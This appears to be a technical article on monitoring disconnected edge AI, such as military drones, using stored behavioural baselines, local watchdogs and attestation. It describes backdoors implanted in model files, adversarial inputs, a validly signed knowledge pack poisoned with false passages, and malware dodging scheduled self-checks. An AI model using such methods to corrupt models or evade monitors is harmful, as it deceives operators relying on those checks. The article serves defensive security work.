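# Detecting manipulation of disconnected edge AI: pre-positioned behavioural baselines and local watchdogs

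## Edge AI without a link, and the ways it can be manipulated

Edge AI is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device where its data originate, rather than in a data centre. Examples from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government authority, include smartphones with on-device assistants, industrial controllers, autonomous vehicles, drones, smart sensors and medical diagnostic devices. Engineers usually train the model centrally on large computers, then copy it to the device. The device then performs inference, which means the model applies the patterns it learned in training to new data, such as a camera frame.

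A small drone might fly above a road and classify the vehicles on it. For every frame, its model returns a label, such as "bus", "lorry" or "armoured vehicle", and a confidence score. Software discards labels whose score is too low, and the drone changes course or files a report based on the rest. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a very similar drone. Its argument is largely military. Both sides in Ukraine have jammed communications links, and a drone that carries its own model can keep working when the radio is useless.

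That independence also means that manipulation can go unnoticed. While the link is up, people elsewhere can check the drone by asking for evidence of the software it holds, looking through its outputs, comparing them with those of other drones, or testing the model again. These are all forms of remote validation, which is any check of a deployed model by a party elsewhere. Once somebody jams the radio, the drone keeps classifying without these checks. If an enemy has altered the model, or has painted a pattern on a lorry that makes the model classify it as a bus, nobody at the base will learn of it until the link returns or the drone lands.

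One proposed answer is to put the checking on the drone as well. Before the flight, the operators record the model's approved state and normal behaviour. This baseline is "pre-positioned" because it is already on board when the link fails. A watchdog, a local monitor separate from the model, compares the running system with the baseline and can act on a mismatch. The benefit depends on how long the drone is on its own and what an attacker has changed.

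### Degrees of disconnection

Military texts speak of DIL conditions (disconnected, intermittent, low-bandwidth) or, as CSIS does, of DDIL, which adds "disrupted". Both terms take in links that work badly as well as links that do not work at all. Campbell (2026), in *Tactical Edge Triad Architecture*, sorts the conditions into three levels by how long the gap lasts:

- Intermittent: minutes to hours, with bursts of some kilobits per second in between. The example is a swarm of drones.
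- Extended: hours to days, with sporadic kilobits. The example is a maritime patrol.
- Prolonged: days to weeks, with a few bits per second when an opportunity arises. The example is an unattended ground sensor.

Bandwidth matters here almost as much as time. Campbell calculates that a sensor report with a quantum-resistant signature would take up 3,428 bytes. Sending it takes about three seconds at 9.6 kilobits per second, his figure for a field radio, and about 45 minutes at ten bits per second. A ten-megabyte model file would take more than two hours even on the faster link. So a drone with an occasional burst of radio can still send short evidence about itself, but hardly its model or its video, and a ground sensor on the slowest link can send almost nothing.

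A different scale comes from Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, who start from how the designers planned the deployment:

- C0: a persistent broadband link, with inference in the cloud or shared between cloud and device.
- C1: the cloud is within reach, but the model runs locally for speed or privacy and can fall back on the cloud.
- C2: the device works offline and synchronises at intervals.
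- C3: there is no routine two-way connection, and updates arrive over controlled channels or on storage media. A permanent one-way gateway belongs here.
- C4: the device is air-gapped. It has no physical connection to an outside network, and people carry out every transfer by hand.

The authors say the scale is their own proposal, not a standard. It is also not strictly a scale of connectivity, because C0 and C1 may have the same link and differ only in where inference runs.

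The two schemes measure different things. A jammed drone is typically a C2 device whose next synchronisation is late. A controller in an air-gapped plant may stay at C4 for years, yet staff in the next room may be able to plug in a laptop and test it. The case for a local watchdog is strongest where a device is both off the network and out of anyone's reach. At C3 and C4, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis expect the decisive risks to be the supply chain for updates, removable media, insiders and covert channels. For equipment in the field, Campbell adds physical capture.

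### Where the proposal comes from

The pairing of baselines with a watchdog comes from a preprint by Campbell, an independent researcher. One table lists six kinds of attack that disconnection makes worse. For "AI manipulation", it gives the problem as "No remote model validation" and the response as "Pre-positioned baselines; local watchdog". In a short later section, the watchdog uses these baselines and responds on its own, following the Simplex architecture, a control engineering design in which a system switches from an unverified advanced controller to one verified as safe when a safety violation is imminent. The section lists four kinds of watchdog, each with an automatic response, which respectively monitor patterns of action, signs of tampering with the model, inputs, and outputs. Campbell also proposes "authority decay", a schedule that removes the device's permissions as the time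 since its last outside verification grows.

Campbell's preprint has not been peer reviewed. He calls the design a conceptual architecture, and there is no prototype. He projects that the watchdog would take about 10 milliseconds to run on a small application processor and 50 on a microcontroller, based on published benchmarks for a network of 10,000 parameters, far fewer than the millions in an ordinary image classifier. He lists detecting more than 90% of adversarial inputs as a design requirement, not a result. He does not explain how to record a baseline or how large a deviation should set off an alarm.

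His two worked scenarios also omit the hard case, a lone device with a learned model whose monitor has only a stored baseline. In the first, a swarm of four to eight drones, the watchdog relies on the other drones. In the second, a ground sensor sits alone for thirty days, but it only compares readings with a threshold, without machine learning, and its watchdog is "self-diagnostic only".

For the watchdog models, Campbell cites his own preprint from the previous month, *Operationalizing the Next-Generation Security Triad* (Campbell, 2025), which has not been peer reviewed either. Its section on AI security describes input and output filters and signed fingerprints of the model, but no watchdog. A separate list of benchmarks sets targets of at least 90% detection of adversarial attacks and at most 5% false positives.

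The idea of a monitor on the device does not depend on Campbell alone. *3D Guard-Layer* (Kurshan, Xie and Franzon, 2025) proposes building one into the hardware, as an extra layer of silicon stacked against the main AI chip, with sensors that follow the chip's activity and "shadow" models that can take over from a compromised model. Like Campbell's proposal, this is a design, so evidence on whether local checking works has to come from the separate parts of such a system. Judging those parts first requires knowing what they are supposed to catch.

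### Where a change can enter

An attacker can interfere at several points between the drone's lens and its report. These points differ in what the attacker must reach and in whether the interference leaves anything for a monitor to find.

#### The stored model file

The drone stores the trained model as a file containing the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and a description of how the network uses them. Anyone who can write to that storage, such as a supplier, a technician or a soldier who has picked up a lost drone, can replace or edit the file, and so can malware with the same access.

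The documented case comes from phones. *DeepPayload* (January 2021) examined Android apps that carried models built with TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, or its mobile version. The researchers could usually find the compiled model among the resource files in the app's package. Their attack gave the compiled model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input. In 18 of the apps, the attack failed because the tool could not decode the models. The only protection the researchers found in the apps that worked against their procedure was a guard against repackaging the whole app. They did not examine models that apps download or keep in external storage, because these are hard to study at scale, but they thought such models were also open to attack.

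These findings concern phone apps from more than five years ago, so they are weak evidence of how drone makers store models now. They do show that an outsider can alter a finished model after release. The altered file survives a restart, and comparing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes, with the approved version's hash can reveal the alteration.

#### The model in memory

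When the drone starts up, it copies the model from storage into working memory and runs that copy. A change to the copy does not alter the stored file, and restarting the drone erases the change. A monitor that checked the file only at start-up would not detect the change.

Kurshan and colleagues list hardware attacks that affect a model while it runs. An attacker can use electromagnetic pulses or voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs the power supply, to cause faults in the chip that make a neural network return wrong results. A hardware trojan, a malicious circuit added during manufacture, can alter the system's behaviour when triggered. They describe these threats in general terms and measure none of them, so there is less evidence for this route than for any other. The attacker also needs unusual access, either to the factory or to the chip's immediate surroundings.

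The smallest devices are hard to defend because they have little computing power. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 survey by Huckelberry and colleagues of machine learning on microcontrollers, which listed fault injection among the hardware threats. According to the survey, several robust countermeasures, including masking and obfuscation, need more computing power than these devices have. Lighter measures are still feasible, such as secure boot, which lets a device start only approved software.

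#### The sensor input

An attacker who cannot touch the drone can still choose what its sensors pick up. An adversarial input is one built to make an unaltered model err. *Smart App Attack* (Huang and Chen, 2022) examined 53 Android apps from Google Play whose developers had adapted publicly available, pre-trained models. Crafted inputs fooled the models in 38 of these apps (71.7%), including popular ones in medicine, automation and finance. The share should not be carried over to drones, because every app in the sample used a model derived from a public one. This gave the attackers a similar model to work from, which the maker of a private model need not provide.

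Outdoors, an attacker may be able to manipulate edge AI through its sensors alone. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security points out that a pattern placed in a camera's view can mislead a vision system without any digital compromise of the device. Kurshan and colleagues also describe altered traffic signs, and false satellite-navigation or lidar (laser distance-measuring) signals that have diverted vehicles and drones. If a system combines several uncertain sources into one estimate, such as a position, a small, steady bias in one source can make the estimate increasingly wrong without an obvious alarm.

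A baseline of files and memory does not detect an adversarial input, because everything still matches. The approved model is making a mistake it was always capable of making. Research on defences for on-device models offers little help so far. Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed 71 works from 2019 to 2025 and found that adversarial attacks made up roughly a third of the attack papers, while no defence paper in the set addressed them. About half of the defence papers dealt with model theft. The review covers only work specific to on-device inference, so it excludes general research on making models robust. Still, the imbalance suggests that a tested input monitor ready for use may be hard to find.

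#### The surrounding data and settings

A model is one component among several. On the drone, other code resizes each frame before the model receives it, and a threshold decides which labels count. A device that runs a language model also has a prompt (the text that instructs the model) and perhaps a store of documents from which the model draws its answers. Someone can change any of these without changing the weights.

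*Beyond the Model* (2023) altered how Android apps prepared data before it reached the model. The goal was an app that worked normally except when it used its AI functions. In a simpler example from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, which involves no learned model, an attacker raises the trigger of a pressure alarm from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch, so the alarm still works but goes off at the wrong pressure.

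The best-measured case is manipulation through documents. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis ran small language models without network access on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. The models answered questions from a "knowledge pack", a collection of text passages with a search index, which the publisher had signed and the device verified before use. The researchers then issued a newer pack under the same valid signature, adding 150 false passages to the original 950. They wrote the false passages for 30 questions that one of the models had previously answered correctly. The device accepted the pack, as its rules required, and the model's correct answers fell from 30 to none. It gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15, and gave some other answer to one.

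The demonstration used one device under conditions that favoured the attacker, with about one false passage for every six genuine ones, and it does not show how few false passages would have been enough. The authors work for securagen.ai, which sells software in this area, though the experiment used open-source tools. The experiment does show that a signature proves who released the data and that nobody has altered them since, but not whether they are true. If the false passages are already in the pack when the operators record their baseline, the baseline will contain them too.

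### Drift looks much the same

Drift is a change in a model's inputs or performance that nobody intended. For example, a model trained on vehicles in summer may have to recognise them in snow, the lens may get scratched, the sensor may age, or a new type of lorry may come into service. On the drone, drift appears as falling confidence, odd labels and frames unlike those in the baseline. Adversarial inputs produce the same effects, and tampering often does too. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security groups these effects together as possible signs of sensor faults, adversarial interference or a degrading model.

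With a working link, an operator can compare drones to help identify the cause of a drop in confidence. If confidence drops on every drone above the valley in the same hour, fog is a good guess, but if it drops on only one, something may be wrong with that drone. Campbell says false sensor data are more dangerous offline because this comparison is lost. A lone watchdog can still check the model file's hash, and a match makes an altered file an unlikely cause. It has more difficulty distinguishing snow from a hostile pattern, because both reach the model through the camera and leave the files intact.

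The difference matters because snow calls for caution and, later, retraining, while hostile interference is a reason to distrust the device and possibly bring it home. A monitor that treats all weather as an attack will flag a large share of normal cases (a high false alarm rate), and people tend to switch such monitors off.

### What the Canadian guidance asks of operators

On 15 July 2026, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security published guidance for organisations that run edge AI. The guidance is advisory, and it indicates what a government agency now regards as ordinary good practice.

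The Centre asks operators to monitor a device's processes, network activity, command sequences, sensor outputs and patterns of use for departures from normal operation. It recommends baselines for single devices or whole fleets "where feasible", so that operators can quickly notice unusual behaviour even when it matches no known attack. Where connections are intermittent, operators should make sure that local protections still work without the cloud security services. A device that crosses a defined threshold can be automatically isolated, limited in how often it acts, or put into a failsafe mode. A failed integrity check should trigger immediate action, while milder anomalies can wait for review, so that staff are not overwhelmed by alerts.

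To guard against tampering, the Centre tells operators to treat models, policies, configuration files and agent logic as critical software. Operators should sign all of these, and the device should verify the signatures before loading them and keep checking their integrity afterwards. This protects much more than the model's weights, and would cover the pressure threshold in the earlier example. The device should also log model-related figures such as confidence levels and the number of inferences, store the logs while offline, and send them later.

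The guidance does not resolve the difficult part of monitoring a device that spends weeks without a link. Its more detailed advice to security staff is to build baselines for each class of device in a SIEM, a central system that collects and analyses security logs. A jammed drone cannot reach such a system. The Centre also recommends regular reviews of past detections to refine the thresholds, which presumes that someone can access those detections. It gives no procedure for recording a baseline on the device itself and no figure for an acceptable deviation. The Centre and Campbell describe what to build, but operators still have to work out these details themselves.

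The Centre does suggest a sensible first exercise, which is to pick one real device and ask what it decides on its own, which inputs influence those decisions, what happens if it fails or an attacker compromises it, and what remains if nobody can trust the AI any longer. For the drone, the second question covers the camera, the navigation signal, the thresholds and any data the operators loaded before take-off, as well as the model file. The table lists each of these routes for manipulation, and drift, with the kind of local check that could in principle detect it. Reference inputs, which appear in three of the rows, are stored test inputs for which the operators know the approved model's correct output.

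| Where the change enters | Example | Local check that could notice it | What can slip past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored model file | A backdoor in a finished model, as in *DeepPayload* | Comparing the file's hash or signature with the baseline before loading | A change that someone made before the operators recorded the baseline |
| Model in memory | Faults from pulses or voltage glitches, as Kurshan and colleagues describe | Repeated hashing of memory; reference inputs during operation | A brief fault between two checks |
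| Sensor input | Crafted inputs, as in Huang and Chen | Comparing live inputs and outputs with recorded normal ranges; comparing one sensor with another | An input that looks ordinary by every recorded measure |
| Pre-processing, thresholds and prompts | An alarm trigger moved from 150 to 500 pounds per square inch | Hashes and signatures for settings as well as the model; reference inputs sent through the whole chain | A harmful setting from someone with authority to sign it |
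| Retrieval documents | The validly signed false pack of Feretzakis and Papaspyridis | Signature and version checks, for unauthorised changes; reference questions, for false content | False content on a subject that no reference question covers |
| No attacker: drift | Snow, a scratched lens, an ageing sensor | Comparing live inputs and outputs with recorded normal ranges | The cause, since the same alarm may mean an attack |

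## What remote validation proves, and what is lost without a connection

While the drone's radio works, the base can request a report of which software it is running. The report alone is weak evidence, because an attacker who has changed the software can usually change the report too. Remote attestation solves this problem by having the device send signed evidence of its software to a distant verifier. It is the most fully developed kind of remote validation, but it proves something quite narrow.

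### Remote attestation, step by step

De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, describe the usual exchange. With a computer at the base as the verifier, it goes like this:

1. The base sends the drone a challenge, a value that it has not used before.
2. The drone's root of trust, a small component that other software on the drone cannot alter, measures the software by computing a hash or similar fingerprint of it.
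3. The root of trust signs the measurement together with the challenge, using a key that no other software can read, and the drone sends the result back.
4. The base checks the signature and the challenge, then compares the measurement with a known-good value for the approved software.

On the simplest devices, one calculation covers both the measuring and the signing:

H = MAC_K(Chal ‖ AR)

Here Chal is the challenge, AR is the content of the memory region under test, and ‖ means joining the two. MAC stands for message authentication code, a short tag that only a holder of the secret key K can compute. The base has the same key and the expected memory content, so it can do the same calculation and compare results. Larger machines often have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that accumulates hashes of the software and signs them along with the challenge.

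The known-good value is already a kind of baseline. In remote attestation, the base stores it and does the comparison, whereas Campbell's proposal puts both on the drone.

The challenge prevents an attacker from recording the drone's evidence, altering the model and then sending the old evidence again. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that widely shared reference software for verifiers did not prevent this. The evidence contained a challenge, but the software never compared it with the one it had just issued, so old evidence still passed. Once Sokolov added the comparison, the same evidence failed on replay. He tested one scheme, with an emulated TPM, and found the same omission in another by reading its source code. The three schemes he audited for other kinds of hardware did make the check. A working connection therefore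 does not guarantee that the base is validating the drone's evidence properly.

Some systems rely on the evidence's timestamp instead of a challenge. Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, used simulated traffic and real attestation hardware to study a roadside unit that decides whether to give an approaching emergency vehicle a green light. The unit renewed the evidence about its own software every two seconds, and a decision took 0.42 seconds on average. The researchers required the evidence to be no older than the time the vehicle needed to reach the junction. At 110 kilometres per hour, a vehicle could request a green light from as close as 17 metres if the evidence was new. It had to be at least 78 metres away if the evidence was two seconds old, and at least 323 metres away if it was ten seconds old, the maximum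 age the verifier accepted.

Those distances apply only to that set-up and that rule. But any attestation result describes the device at an earlier moment, and an attacker may have changed the device since. Passing attestation at take-off is therefore very little evidence of a drone's state six hours later.

### Proof of execution

Attestation checks the software on the drone but not what the drone computes. The approved model could remain unchanged in memory while malware alongside it writes "bus" into every report. To address this, proof of execution has the root of trust oversee one run of a chosen function, then sign the function's code and output together with the challenge.

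In *VECODI*, Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) built such a system for very small devices. Their development board had a 110-megahertz Arm Cortex-M33 processor and 256 kilobytes of working memory. Their image classifier took up about 76 kilobytes. A secure area of the processor, a simple trusted execution environment, holds the signing key.

Each run starts with a signed request that contains a counter, which serves as the challenge. The secure area checks the request and switches off interrupts so no other software can interrupt the run. It then starts a function that reads the sensor and passes the image directly to the model. When the function finishes, the secure area signs the output together with the counter and the identities of the code and the model. If the device restarts before the run finishes, it produces no proof.

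One inference took 1,161.76 milliseconds with this protection and 1,160.93 without, a difference of 0.83 milliseconds or 0.07%. This excludes the signature, which took another 230 milliseconds. Kiri and colleagues count it separately because the system they compare against would also have to sign its results. For an operator whose device signs nothing today, nearly all the added time would come from the signature, which increases the running time by about a fifth. In a trial with a camera, each image took about 1.43 seconds. That might be fast enough for a ground sensor, but a drone following several vehicles would need a faster processor, mainly because inference is so slow on this board.

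The researchers tried several attacks, including reading protected memory and replaying an old request, and the system blocked them all. This was a light test, with one attempt per type of attack. They excluded fault injection and invasive changes to the hardware, so the results provide little evidence about the security of a drone that an enemy has captured and taken to a laboratory. The guarantee also holds only if the inference function has no exploitable bugs. Because interrupts are off during each run, a sensor that relies on them would need an extension that the researchers describe but did not build.

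### Is the output right?

A distant party might want to check three separate things:

- **Which software is installed.** Remote attestation can show this.
- **Whether a given output came from that software.** Proof of execution can show this.
- **Whether the output is right for what the sensor recorded.** Neither method can show this.

In the painted lorry example, the model is the approved one, the image came straight from the camera, nobody interfered with the calculation, and every signature is valid, but the label "bus" is still wrong. *TinyMLOps* (2022), a survey of the practical problems of running models on small devices, notes that proofs of computation can show that an unmodified model made a prediction, but the model may still have made a mistake or been given a forged input.

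The base needs correct answers to check the drone's labels against, and it often has none even when the link is excellent. *TinyMLOps* notes that devices working without human involvement produce unlabelled data. An analyst could watch the drone's video and label the vehicles by hand, but this is tedious and needs a fast link. The base can also send test images with known answers, or compare several drones over the same road. These checks may reveal that something is wrong with the model, but they cannot confirm that it labelled a particular lorry correctly. Losing the radio therefore matters less here than it first appears to, because the base could rarely confirm labels even with a connection.

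Attestation also relies on the known-good value being sound. If the operators approved a model that already contained a backdoor, the drone will pass every time. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, from September 2026, separates attestation from provenance, which is evidence of where a component came from and how it was built. An approved device can load a poisoned model, and a sound model can run on a compromised device, so Microsoft wants the verifier to check both. Most provenance checks belong before deployment, when the operators still have a link and time to investigate.

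### What fits through a slow link

Remote validation needs little bandwidth. The table shows how long several kinds of evidence take to send over Campbell's field radio, which carries 1,200 bytes per second, assuming the drone has the whole link to itself and nothing has to be resent.

| What the drone sends | Size | Time at 9.6 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A 32-byte hash with a conventional 64-byte signature | 96 bytes | 0.08 seconds |
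| A 32-byte hash with a 3,309-byte quantum-resistant signature | 3,341 bytes | 2.8 seconds |
| The whole classifier used by Kiri and colleagues | About 76 kilobytes | About 1 minute |
| A whole 2-gigabyte model | 2 billion bytes | About 19 days |

The larger signature is the size of an ML-DSA-65 signature. ML-DSA-65 is the middle of three settings in a US standard for signatures that should withstand quantum computers. Campbell gives 2,420 bytes for a signature at the smallest setting, which would cut the time to about two seconds.

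The drone reads the whole model and radios back only a hash, which the base compares with the value it already expects. The hash is 32 bytes long whether the model takes up 76 kilobytes or 2 gigabytes, so checking a large model doesn't require the 19 days it would take to send the file. For a very small model, sending the complete file is also practical.

A drone that gets a burst of radio every hour can therefore answer a fresh challenge every hour. On the slowest links, at ten bits per second, evidence with a quantum-resistant signature takes 45 minutes to send, so it is at least that old when it arrives. A conventional signature would cut that to a little over a minute, which is a reason to think carefully before using quantum-resistant ones on everything.

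### The exact sense of "no remote model validation"

Campbell's phrase "No remote model validation" covers all his levels of disconnection, including the intermittent one. The claim is too strong for a device that still gets bursts of radio. By the arithmetic above, such a device could complete an attestation in one burst. The broader claim that nobody can check a deployed edge model remotely is false, since attestation exists for this purpose and works on microcontrollers.

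The claim is much stronger when there is no link at all, because the base cannot send a fresh challenge. The drone can choose its own challenge number, but the base cannot use that number to tell when the drone produced the evidence.

A disconnected drone also loses its outside verifier. It can still hash its model and compare the result with a stored value, but the comparison now runs on the machine that may have been compromised. Nikou and colleagues had the same problem in their test system, where the software under test, the verifier and the decision-making program all ran on one computer. They accept that an attacker who took over that computer could suppress or ignore a bad verdict. A security chip can protect the evidence, but it cannot force compromised software to act on it. They propose moving the verifier to a separate machine, or having the traffic signal's controller obtain the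 verdict independently. A watchdog on a drone is meant to provide some of that separation within a single aircraft.

Finally, nobody can intervene remotely. Microsoft lists live detection, policy updates and revocation among the things disconnected deployments cannot rely on. If operators learn on the second day of a mission that their supplier delivered a model with a backdoor, they cannot send the drone a command to stop using it. Permissions that expire on their own are a partial substitute, because they end without a message. Campbell's authority decay works this way, although something on the drone still has to enforce the expiry.

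A narrower version of the claim holds. While a device has no link at all, nobody elsewhere can obtain fresh evidence of its state, judge that evidence independently or act on the result. Once the link returns, the base can still find out quite a lot.

### Measurements that wait for collection

A device can measure its own software on a schedule and keep the results until somebody collects them. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, designed this method for devices that work unattended. At each scheduled time t, the device stores a record:

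M_t = ⟨t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t))⟩

The record holds the time, a hash H of the memory at that time, and a tag computed from both with the secret key K. These records can be kept in unprotected storage. Malware can delete or alter them, but it cannot forge a valid tag without the key, so a missing or damaged record is a warning.

The method has two intervals, one between measurements and one between collections. If a jammed drone measures itself every ten minutes for six hours, it will have 36 records when the link returns. Each record takes 8 bytes for the time, 32 for the hash and 32 for the tag, so the drone must send 2,592 bytes, which takes about two seconds at 9.6 kilobits per second. A ground sensor that measures itself hourly for thirty days would have 720 records, which would take about 43 seconds to send at the same rate. The storage must have room for every record made between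 collections, because the device overwrites the oldest ones first.

If the drone's hash changed after two hours, the base will learn this four hours later, too late to prevent anything. If the drone comes back into contact, the base can still work out which reports came from an altered model and discard them. If the drone crashes or the enemy captures it, the records may never reach anyone.

The device's clock needs as much protection as its key. Carpent and colleagues describe an attack in which malware is present during a measurement, deletes the incriminating record and turns the clock back. After the malware has left, the device takes a clean measurement for the same time slot. Malware that knows the schedule can also enter and leave between two measurements, without tampering with the clock or the records. Irregular intervals make this harder, as long as the malware cannot read from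 the timer when the next measurement is due.

Measuring more often narrows the gap but interrupts the device's work. An 8-megahertz processor took about seven seconds to measure 10 kilobytes of memory, while a 1-gigahertz board took 0.29 seconds to measure 10 megabytes. The time grew in proportion to the amount of memory, so the 1-gigahertz board would need roughly a minute to measure a 2-gigabyte model. That is a long time to interrupt a busy drone's main computer, though Carpent and colleagues suggest rescheduling a measurement that clashes with an urgent task.

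De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues argue that repeated measurement cannot close the gap without unacceptable overhead. They propose a small piece of hardware that records when the program memory last changed, in a place software cannot edit. Attestation then covers this record too. When the device next contacts the base, the base learns how long the program has been unchanged, and malware that erased itself in the meantime still leaves a suspiciously recent date. They built this for microcontrollers that run programs directly from program memory, so it would need adapting for a drone whose main computer first copies the model into working memory.

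In other designs, the device starts attestation itself. *SeED* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and Zeitouni, 2017) proposed this so that attackers could not overwhelm the device with fake requests. *DB-PAISA* (2024) describes a version in which the device also creates its own challenge. Because such a device can store the hash of its approved software, it can report whether it is running that software, and the verifier no longer needs to know the correct hash. This is close to a local watchdog, but its purpose is still to send the report to someone else.

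The more recent *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification* (2026) addresses the missing challenge, although its subject is proving how a person wrote a text. The verifier issues a challenge before the link drops. The device then produces a chain of checkpoints, computing each with a deliberately slow function from the previous checkpoint and new data about the writer's behaviour. An attacker cannot prepare the chain in advance without predicting that behaviour. Camera frames might serve the same purpose on a drone, but the paper's argument rests on human input being unpredictable, and footage of an empty road at night may be rather predictable. Even if the method worked on a drone, it would improve the evidence that the base receives later and would not help anyone to act sooner.

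### Why proofs of inference do not replace the base

A cryptographic proof of inference is a short mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output. Another party can check it without repeating the whole calculation, and some versions do not need a trusted chip on the device. Such proofs might seem to remove a drone's need for the base.

The amount of computation required is one obstacle. *TinyMLOps* reported in 2022 that the best methods added only about 5% to the running time for recognising handwritten digits and for a standard speech task, but still needed an extremely large amount of computation for large models. Those figures are old, and the tasks were small even then. In 2026, Kiri and colleagues still considered cryptographic methods too computationally demanding for low-power devices, although they gave no measurements. Their own hardware-based proof took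 230 milliseconds on a slow processor, which is a better guide to what a small device can handle today.

Proofs that took less computation would still need something to check them. The drone's flight controller could do it before acting on a label, which would help against malware that swaps the model or invents results. But the check would then be local, and an attacker who controlled the flight controller could ignore a failure. If the drone instead stored the proofs for the base to check, they would arrive as late as the self-measurements do. Neither arrangement would catch the painted lorry, because the approved model did label it a bus and the proof would be valid.

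## Recording normal behaviour before deployment

A hash identifies the drone's approved model but does not show how that model behaves. The watchdog therefore also needs a record of the model's normal behaviour, which the operators make while the drone is still on a bench and they have good reason to trust it. Campbell does not specify what this record should contain, but studies of the separate measurements give a fairly clear idea.

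### What the baseline contains

The most direct component is the set of reference inputs, which for the drone are images of vehicles. Each comes with the label and confidence score that the approved model gave it, and a tolerance, which is the largest difference the watchdog treats as harmless.

The expected answer is whatever the approved model returned, even if it was wrong. If the approved model always called a certain snowplough a lorry, the expected answer is "lorry", and a later answer of "snowplough" is evidence that something has changed.

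The other components describe the model while it works:

| Component | What the operators record | What a mismatch may reveal | Harmless causes of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference inputs | Label, score and tolerance for each input | Changed weights, pre-processing or thresholds | Numerical noise, a software update |
| Outputs and confidence | How often each label occurs and how the scores are spread | A model that has begun to favour one label | Different traffic or weather |
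| Internal activations | Typical values inside the network | A change too small to alter a label | Numerical noise, unfamiliar scenes |
| Latency | Time per inference over many runs | A different model, or extra code | Heat, other programs |
| Power use | Consumption during an inference | Changed weights or instructions | Electrical noise, temperature, other components |

The baseline also needs a description of the conditions it covers, such as season, light, altitude, temperature and type of camera. Without this description, nobody can tell later whether a mismatch is surprising.

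Latency is the easiest of these to measure. A typical image classifier performs the same number of operations on every frame, so a lasting jump in latency suggests a different model or added code. An attacker who edits the weights but keeps the network's structure does not change the latency.

Activations, the intermediate values that a network computes on the way to its output, are too numerous to store in full. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) compressed the activations of language models into short fingerprints using a random projection, a fixed calculation that shortens lists of numbers while roughly preserving the distances between them. They tested whether the fingerprints could distinguish a model from a version with its weights reduced to 4 bits each. The AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing, exceeded 0.999 after only two tokens (words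 or parts of words). A test based only on the tokens themselves needed up to 300 to do as well. A watchdog that can read activations may therefore need fewer reference inputs, although these experiments ran on data-centre hardware.

*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) used power measurements to detect modified models on a microcontroller with an Arm Cortex-M4 processor. It recorded the voltage across a small resistor in the power supply in a trusted setting before deployment, then compared later measurements with this template. In a single measurement, noise hid the difference between an image classifier and a copy retrained on false data. Averaging 150 measurements made the difference visible, and the finished method needed only five inferences per check. Across 1,600 test cases, with four small models and three kinds of attack, it caught every modified model and raised no false alarms.

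That result is impressive, but the setting is narrow, and the method suits a ground sensor better than a drone. Paul and Zuzak assume that the device runs a single application, whereas a drone's main computer may also process video and plan a route, which adds to the noise. They note that even on the microcontroller, heat and active peripherals can make two measurements differ when nothing is wrong.

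### The finished model on the actual device

Engineers usually shrink a model before they put it on a small device. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning removes weights that seem to matter little. Both alter some outputs, and the 4-bit experiment shows that a good test will detect these changes. Operators therefore have to record the baseline from the compressed model. If they record it from the full-size model, the approved compressed model will look like a tampered one.

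The hardware matters because computers round numbers as they calculate. With rounding, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders. Karvonen and colleagues tested one language model with a baseline that accepted results from two kinds of graphics processor as normal. The wider range made a small change to the model's sampling settings hard to detect, though larger changes still stood out. The problem largely disappeared when the hardware matched. An operator with two kinds of drone computer is therefore better off recording a baseline for each.

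The software around the model can also change while the model file stays identical. An update might replace the library that resizes frames or the one that multiplies matrices. The file's hash still matches, but the model may receive slightly different images or round its sums differently. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) presents a tool for detecting such software changes. When an engineer saves a model, the tool writes a small companion file with the model's hash, the Python version, the platform, and the versions of any of nine common packages it finds. Before the model next loads, the tool compares the current versions of the relevant packages with that record.

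In 14 controlled cases, the tool reported the relevant version changes and ignored updates to unrelated packages. A check took about 0.03 seconds for a 10-mebibyte file and 3.3 seconds for a 1-gibibyte file. The tool detects version differences, but Dhekne did not measure whether they changed any model's outputs. The record also has gaps that matter for the drone. It does not fully cover hardware, graphics drivers or the system's own libraries, and none of the nine packages is a neural-network framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. By default, the tool warns about changed versions but still loads the model, which is of little use on a drone with nobody to read the warning.

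Operators can learn more by checking version records and reference inputs together than by checking either alone. If the versions differ but every reference input still gives the stored answer, the update was probably harmless. Operators have a stronger reason to suspect tampering or a hardware fault if the answers have changed while the versions match.

Putting these points together gives a recording procedure along these lines:

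1. Compress the model, then freeze it along with its settings and pre-processing code.
2. Install everything on the type of device that will fly, and record the version of every component.
3. Run each reference input many times, with the device cold, hot, idle and busy, to see how much the results vary on their own.
4. Record outputs, confidence, activations, latency and power across the conditions in which the drone will work.
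5. Run the watchdog on normal data that played no part in the earlier steps, to estimate its false alarm rate.
6. Sign the baseline and give it a version number.

A planned software update means repeating much of this, which is a real cost for a fleet with frequent updates.

### How many reference inputs are enough

Suppose that tampering changes the model's answer on a share p of all inputs. A randomly drawn input misses the change with probability 1 − p. If the operators draw k inputs independently, all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one reveals it is:

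1 − (1 − p)^k

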